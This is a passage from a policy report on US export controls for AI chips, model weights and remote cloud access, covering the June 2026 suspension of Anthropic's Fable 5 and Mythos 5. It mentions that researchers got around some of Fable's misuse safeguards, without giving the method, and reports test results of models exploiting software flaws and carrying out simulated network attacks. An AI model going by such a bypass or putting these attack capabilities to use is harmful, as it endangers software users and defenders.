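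Congress has meanwhile moved toward a ban. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Officials already refuse Blackwell sales under existing rules, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy. The 30-day review could apply to chips such as the H200.

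Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025. Congressional leaders planned to pair the AI OVERWATCH Act with the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips. Faisal describes Senator Tim Scott's endorsement of the chip bills on 3 December as the last approval leaders needed. Five days later the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still an unnumbered House draft, and no ban had become law.

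### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that refusing to sell chips to China gives the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Their work exposes faults that Huawei can fix, and the better software attracts more developers. Huawei also earns money that would have gone to Nvidia, and it may eventually compete with Nvidia abroad.

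Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreats. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, suggests that Chinese chips could help move the center of AI development toward China. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the chip provisions kept out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry.

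Critics reply that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. If Huawei already sells every chip it makes, an H200 sold in China adds to the country's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. CFR estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress adds that while manufacturing capacity is scarce, the United States loses more computing power from each H200 exported than China gains, because the same capacity could make newer and faster chips for American buyers.

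The critics have the stronger case on quantity as long as Huawei sells every chip it makes. Their case would weaken if Chinese memory production grew enough to leave Huawei with unsold chips, because Nvidia's sales would then take business from Huawei. Beijing's behavior weakens both sides' arguments. Chinese regulators who bar Nvidia chips to protect domestic ones will probably not let Nvidia keep the market, whatever Washington allows, and they might not have let companies buy three million H200s either.

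Nvidia's argument about software is stronger because it does not depend on how many chips Huawei makes. DeepSeek's engineers have already adapted their code to Ascend, and later sales of Nvidia chips will not undo that work. It is unclear how much unrestricted sales would have slowed the adaptation, since Beijing wanted a domestic alternative regardless. DeepSeek's published code also runs on Blackwell, so companies can develop for both platforms.

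CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that export controls succeed only if they prevent both large-scale smuggling and a viable alternative from Huawei and SMIC, and that they can at best slow either one. By that standard, the controls on HBM seem to have worked better than the controls on chips.

### Smuggled chips and other suppliers

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which supports the low end, but the higher figures depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being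 smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

The formal test excludes smuggled chips, but they still affect how much a control achieves. A Chinese company that can get smuggled H100s has less need for an Ascend or a licensed H200, though it pays more for the smuggled chips and may not get the manufacturer's support.

Companies in other countries seem unlikely to legally supply China with finished chips that replace American ones. A designer in South Korea, Japan or Europe would normally need TSMC or Samsung to manufacture a competitive chip and would buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. All of these companies depend on American technology, so the foreign direct product rule can cover their products. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same limited supply of Chinese HBM, so having more designers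 does not necessarily mean more chips.

Korean memory makers could do more to help Huawei than any foreign chip designer. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would rise from about 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents. That would greatly increase China's supply, though it would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimate is a rough guide to what unrestricted Korean sales could do.

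The American controls of December 2024 are the main barrier to sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The memory shortage also reduces the incentive to sell there, since Samsung and SK Hynix, like ASML, can sell elsewhere for now. Once the shortage ends, the United States may need South Korea's agreement as well as its own rule to keep restricting these sales.

Equipment controls can also limit the supply of Chinese AI chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expected to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. That growth depends partly on foreign tools beyond the lithography machines it has already stockpiled. Dutch and Japanese government decisions on equipment and servicing could therefore do more to determine how many Ascends Huawei makes in 2028 than any license for an Nvidia chip.

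## AI model weights and access to running models

Huawei can replace Nvidia's chips only as fast as Chinese factories can make processors and memory, but a company that publishes model weights does not face this limit. Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under 40 minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original.

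### Why weights are hard to withhold

A government that regrets a sale of chipmaking machines still has some leverage over the buyer, because the machines need spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers. Model weights need none of these. A developer can take down the download page, but everyone who already has the file can keep it, run it and pass it on. One open release therefore makes the model available in every country at once, including countries whose usual suppliers had agreed to withhold such models.

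García-Alonso and Hartley assume that the danger depends on the best product anyone exports, which fits open weights almost exactly. In the three-supplier model, once C publishes an AI model's weights, A and B gain nothing by withholding models of the same quality. They can punish C afterwards, but C cannot take the release back.

Controls on chips still limit what a country can do with a model whose weights it has downloaded, because running the model takes chips. One copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes up the memory of about 20 H200s, and serving many users takes far more chips.

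Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, in the Chicago Policy Review, observes that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the capability has spread. Some capability can spread through access alone, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic, a leading American developer, has accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of distilling its models.

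### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to a broad set of countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export without a license, except to arms-embargoed countries.

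BIS exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each release of a stronger open-weight model would narrow the control.

This second exemption built a foreign availability test into the rule. Suppose three closed models score 55, 70 and 80 on some measure of power and the best open model scores 60. The control covers the closed models at 70 and 80. If a Chinese company then publishes an open model that scores 72, the closed model at 70 is no longer controlled. No exporter has to file a claim that the Defense Department could delay.

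Under the exemption, an American open model could release a competitor's closed model from controls, although the formal procedure counts only foreign sources. A foreign closed model did not have this effect, even if its developer sold access to it worldwide.

The reach of the controls also depended on how officials measured a model's power. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds based on training computation could miss abilities that developers add by other means, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. If an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations matched a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, officials who compared training computation would keep the closed model under control even though anyone could download an equally capable model.

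On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the exemption was never tested in practice.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people.

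Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States, could get access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that day.

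The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only a few minor findings.

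Anthropic's defense was in effect a claim of foreign availability. The company found in tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

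Anthropic had a stake in its own assessment, although others could repeat the tests. Only Kimi K2.7 would have counted under the formal procedure, since the other models Anthropic named were American. The evidence also covered only what the bypass had revealed. It supported restoring Fable well, but did not show that anyone outside the United States could match Mythos.

Commerce relaxed the control in two steps. A second letter on 26 June exempted Mythos 5, but not Fable, for a list of trusted American partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July.

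In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations while Anthropic negotiated access for foreign partners.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a control while others offer comparable capabilities. Those alternatives may have weakened the government's case, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Secretary Lutnick citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" instead. His reason fits the added safeguards better than foreign competition does.

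Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June letter as proof that the Pentagon was right. But that month OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
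|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All developers | Anthropic |
| What needed a license | Exports of closed weights above the threshold | Any foreign person's access to two models |
| Allies | Exception for companies based in certain allied countries | No exception |
| Comparable models elsewhere | Exempted closed models weaker than the best open one | No provision |
| How long it lasted | Rescinded before companies had to comply | 18 days |

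### Whether access is an export

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement at once, without publishing a rule. The June letter relied on both a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person.

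The larger problem was that someone who queries a model receives only its answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export if the technology was not transferred. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it amounts to a "release." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably does not qualify, because the user never sees the weights or the code.

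The government could have replied that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat showing a foreigner that version as a release.

An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, which left the question unsettled. The government took one evening to shut off a product used worldwide, and the Atlantic Council still sees the episode as a troubling precedent.

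### How allies reacted

The letter applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. At the G7, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced systems.

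Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that European customers and governments then looked for alternatives to American technology, and that their distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry expects the Anthropic cutoff to strengthen a movement already under way, with some 46 governments funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026.

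Few of those projects can produce a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of training one rises two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for such systems. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, describes foreigners as choosing between American models that Washington can cut off and domestic or open models, many of them Chinese.

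Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines target China, and the worry is that an ally will sell to it. But China also supplies open models, so when Washington withholds a model from its allies, Chinese companies can offer one instead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that this is already happening. The day after the June letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised that it had no borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, Alibaba's open model family. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent among the top models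 in 2026.

These facts show demand for Chinese models, but most are weak evidence of the ban's effect. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the letter changed how the company sold GLM-5.2, not whether it built the model. The rise on OpenRouter began long before June, and price is an obvious cause. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. A better test would be whether allied governments and large companies changed contracts after June.

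Chinese open models also leave an ally partly dependent on China. A government that builds on Qwen can keep using the version it has downloaded whatever Beijing does, but it needs Alibaba to publish the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most people underestimate both how capable open models are as a hedge and how politically exposed they are.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are rough. In June 2026 Gordon reported that one Chinese developer put itself three to six months behind the best models, though that self-assessment may be flattering.

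There is better evidence on hacking, the ability behind the June letter. In July, British and American government testers published a comparison of Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize it and conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Another simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

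| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would get less from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, but a model that anyone could soon download did complete the whole network attack once. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that in earlier British tests, GPT-5.5 finished a simulated attack of this kind in two of ten tries and a preview of Mythos in three.

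If the Chinese developer's estimate is right and the 2025 exemption had still applied, a new closed model would have become exempt from the control three to six months after its release. If BIS had compared only hacking ability, Kimi K3's July scores would not have exempted the leading closed models. A developer that keeps its strongest model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can have a longer lead than comparisons of public models show.

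A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders have access to the models and use the time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. The June letter took the models away from security teams in allied countries, and at first from American ones too, so it shortened the period it was meant to protect. A narrower control that barred hostile users but let trusted foreign defenders keep their access would use the delay better. It would require Anthropic and other companies to verify their customers' identities, which Anthropic could not do in June.

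### The encryption precedent

Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Encryption is the best-known example. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export software with keys of up to 40 bits, while American customers could buy 128-bit versions. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In January 1997, graduate student Ian Goldberg used university computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

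Foreigners could get strong encryption despite U.S. export limits. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP offered it in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The U.S. government lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

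In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran American export controls for much of the 1990s, lists encryption among the technologies for which strict controls led buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own. Offering Mythos to approved American organizations and Fable to the rest of the world also resembles the old split between 128-bit and 40-bit encryption software, though Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos before the government stepped in.

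AI models differ most from encryption in how hard they are for others to make. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and a good programmer could turn it into a working product, so 35 countries had suppliers. Very few companies can train a model near the frontier, and nearly all the leading open models are Chinese. The United States can therefore expect fewer competitors than it had in encryption, and it can slow some of them by restricting their access to chips.

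A foreign buyer with a sound 128-bit cipher in 1998 had little reason to want a better one from an American company. AI models keep improving, so a buyer with last spring's open model still lacks capabilities that the newest closed model has. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead of a few months each time a new model appears, whereas the American advantage in encryption disappeared for good once foreign products were strong.

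The encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so American officials could not stop people from using it once they had a copy. Washington could cut off access to Fable in an evening because Anthropic ran the model. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 still needs a data center full of advanced chips to offer it widely. If it cannot buy the chips, it may be able to rent them.

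## Data centers abroad and remote access to chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad, because American rules, as usually interpreted, did not treat renting as an export. Representative Josh Gottheimer described such customers as "simply renting what they can't buy," according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

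Since October 2023, the United States has required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company could not freely stock its own data center in Malaysia with these chips, but it could rent access to chips in someone else's.

### Who could stop it

Four parties have some power over a rented chip, and each sees a different part of the transaction.

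| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer and delivery address, and the chips' location if the buyer runs tracking software | Who rents the chips |
| Data center operator | The customer's stated identity, payments, hours of chip use and power draw | The customer's real owner, if it hides behind a shell company |
| Host government | Building permits, electricity use, customs and company records | Individual customers, unless operators must report them |
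| US government | License applications, exporters' reports and intelligence | The inside of a foreign data center, unless the host cooperates |

A data center's operator knows the most about how its chips are used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing and usage records as ready for monitoring now, because cloud companies already collect them. Software can also guess what a customer is doing from power and network use. In one set of tests it recognized AI training 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks are simple for one company to run, but a customer that fails them can split its order among several providers.

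Host governments and intelligence agencies can look for heavy, steady electricity use. Ansari notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. They also don't show the customer's nationality, which the American rules depend on.

The data center operator has the least incentive to scrutinize its customers, because they pay it. A 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, leaving Washington to rely mainly on controlling the supply of chips.

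### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) set up a scheme to approve foreign data centers in advance, so that they could receive chips without a license for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this idea worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups, limited how many chips most of them could import, and controlled closed model weights.

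| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favored allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands | No cap |
| Middle group | Most other countries | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| Embargoed states | China, Russia, Iran and others, plus Macau | Near-total denial |

The basic cap per country was 790 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Small buyers could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without drawing on their country's allowance.

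Approved operators could exceed the caps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two kinds. A "universal" operator, from the United States or a favored ally, could build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced AI computing in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A "national" operator could come from the middle group and needed approval for each country. By the end of 2027 it could have installed about 320,000 H100s in one country, more than six times the basic cap.

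The caps limited how much computing power a barred customer could find in any one country, and approved operators had to accept security and reporting conditions. But the caps did not restrict which customers could use the chips. If a country put its whole allowance of 50,000 chips in one place and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlled models, in about two months. A Chinese company that rented the whole site could have trained such a model there.

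The middle group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them the NATO allies Poland and Portugal. The European Commission objected that all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. A cap on Poland but not Germany was also hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely.

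Companies also protested, and Morrison Foerster cites their objections and those of partner governments as the background to the repeal. When BIS announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, it argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status." President Trump was in Riyadh that day, starting a tour of Gulf states whose chip imports the rule would have capped.

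The complaints about the country groups were reasonable, but they did not address the problem of rented chips, and BIS had no replacement ready. A draft that leaked in March 2026 would have graded projects by size instead of by country. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, a Blackwell chip, would have faced light review. For purchases above 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but worried that officials would use it as leverage over allies. The administration withdrew the draft within days.

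### The rules of 2026

The repeal of the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether the older requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied. BIS (2026) said in guidance dated 31 May that it did, because it predated the rule. BIS also said that genuine data center operators did not have to shut down. The guidance clarified who could receive chips but did not address renting them.

BIS closed most of that gap in November. A BIS press release (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement before, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The timing was also political. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the change the first policy response to that month's Nvidia scandal.

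The rule regulates the chips themselves, so it does not need to define renting as an export. It covers new shipments to data centers that serve Chinese companies, as well as chips that are already abroad. For example, if an operator in Osaka bought chips to serve Japanese banks and now wants to rent them to a company in Shanghai, it needs a license even though no chip has moved, because American law can treat a change of use within one country as a "transfer." Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

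The threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals 750 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed a customer would need more than four years of continuous use to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule leaves room for running models and training modest ones. Operators must count the combined computing power of data centers they have networked to work as one. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies. This would work much better for running a finished model, which divides easily among sites, than for training a large one.

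The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos and products for users, because it considered them less dangerous. Online retailers and social media companies run these systems on the same kinds of chips that train language models, so an operator will have to judge whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model. Ansari's doubts about disguised workloads apply here.

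License officers will consider applications case by case. Operators may contest parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable." The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The license requirement applies to chips that are exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover remote use of chips in U.S. data centers. Covering that use would require a control on access itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would give BIS the power to impose one. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June, is much milder and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse. The AI Overwatch Act, mainly a ban on chip sales, also has language on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, according to Faisal. None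 of the three bills had become law by early December.

### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from less than 100 kilometers away. Delays in network equipment make the chip look farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell Singapore reliably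 from the neighboring Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, but good enough to show that a chip is not in Shanghai.

In early November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the demand to all "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. They will have to use Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software, and Nvidia will apply the remote access rule to its servers worldwide, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A new compliance chief will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

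Nvidia's requirement could work faster than a law, because Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips and can refuse an operator without proving anything in court. Its weakness is that Nvidia profits from the sales it is policing. Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement. The tool covers about 100,000 processors, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026.

Location tracking can expose an operator that resells its chips to a smuggler, but it can't show who is renting them remotely. Even if a chip's location report correctly places it in Malaysia, someone still has to check the operator's customer records to find out whether a customer in Beijing is using it.

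### Competition among host states

Host governments could check those records, but they compete for data centers. Suppose countries M and T both want a data center that would be worth 10 to either. The operator expects some Chinese customers and prefers a host that does not check the records. If both countries check, or neither does, each has an even chance of getting the data center, so each can expect 5. If both check, each also gains 1 in security.

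| | T is strict | T is lax |
|---|---|---|
| M is strict | M gets 6, T gets 6 | M gets 0, T gets 10 |
| M is lax | M gets 10, T gets 0 | M gets 5, T gets 5 |

Both hosts would rather be strict together than lax together, but each does better by being lax whatever the other does. This is the collaboration problem from the three-supplier model, with many more countries that could cheat, since any country with land, electricity and a network connection can house a data center. With ten strict hosts, each expects only 1 from the data center plus 1 in security, so the gain from being the only lax host rises from 4 to 8.

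A host country may also gain less than 1 from security. Countries that do not see China as a threat have little reason to care whether a Chinese company trains a model in their territory, so for them the situation is ordinary free riding.

Washington can change these numbers because every host depends on it for chips. In the two-country example, a penalty above 5 makes it better for M to be strict whatever T does. In November, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with such penalties, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Under the worldwide license requirement, by contrast, if an operator needs permission to serve Chinese customers wherever it builds, it gains nothing by leaving M for T, at least as long as Washington can detect unlicensed rentals equally well in both.

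The Diffusion Rule also let a government double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The November rule offers no comparable benefit. It requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. This may well reduce smuggling, but it invites the suspicion, familiar from CoCom, that American controls protect American business.

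An operator could also move to a country outside the five, such as the Philippines. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, but usually does so only after the chips have begun to arrive. Detection is slow even in a well-run host state. In November, House Democrats were still seeking records of an investigation into suspected chip diversion involving Megaspeed in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

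There is little public evidence that a strict host country has lost a data center to a lax one. Operators rarely explain why they chose a site, and power supply and land may matter more than customer checks. An American cloud company with few Chinese customers might prefer a strict host, because it could lose its licenses over a scandal.

### The Gulf deal

The Gulf states show that Washington can win concessions from countries that need its permission to import advanced chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, unlike Malaysia, have needed American licenses for these chips since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips for two companies, one in each country, according to Fudan University. The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and pledged to invest about $1.4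 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

At 2.5 H100s each, the approved chips equal about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the 81,000 that Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's Horinger campus. An even split would give each country about 44,000, just under the cap in the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had repealed. The main change from the old rule was that each country negotiated for its chips, whereas the rule would have allowed any country in the middle group this many by quota.

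The approval also covered only a small part of what the Gulf plans to build. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Even if all 35,000 chips went there, they would draw 70 megawatts at about 2 kilowatts each with cooling, less than 2 percent of the total. The UAE will need many more licenses to fill the site, so it has a much stronger reason to keep Washington satisfied about its customers than a country that already has all the chips it wants.

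By the same figures, an operator that rented just 1 percent of the approved chips remotely to a Chinese company would cross the November threshold. American officials cannot detect a share that small from outside the building, so they depend on the operator's records and on the host's willingness to let them inspect.

At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.4 billion, a thousandth of the investment pledge, so the pledge should not be read as their price. Such pledges often include investments that would have happened anyway. The deal suggests that a rich host will accept conditions on Huawei and security, but it is weaker evidence that other hosts could afford similar terms. Indonesia and Thailand have far less to offer, and negotiating such deals country by country takes time. The administration's American AI Exports Program, launched in March 2026, might make this easier by offering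 foreign buyers ready-made packages of American chips, models and security measures.

### Where a refused customer could go

A Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips could try a cloud company based in an allied country. Allied controls on services are narrow, so an operator there could usually serve the customer without breaking its own country's law, but American law would still apply. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so switching to a chip designed in Europe or made in South Korea would rarely help. The allied operator would be relying on the US government not to notice, or on its own government to defend it as European governments defended their companies in the pipeline dispute. No allied government has yet treated renting chips to Chinese companies as a matter of principle, as the Dutch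 government has with ASML's exports.

Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also run data centers abroad. They need a license for new Nvidia chips, so their alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips, which they might use in a friendly country despite BIS's warning about them.

Supply is the harder limit. Replacing the computing power approved for the two Gulf companies would take about 175,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, or 12 percent of its expected 2026 output. Customers in China already want more than Huawei can deliver, so any chip shipped to Malaysia is one fewer for them. Hosts therefore have no large alternative to American chips for now, which gives Washington most of its influence over them. That influence will shrink if Chinese factories solve their memory shortage and Huawei has chips to spare for export.

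## Designs for an allied control regime

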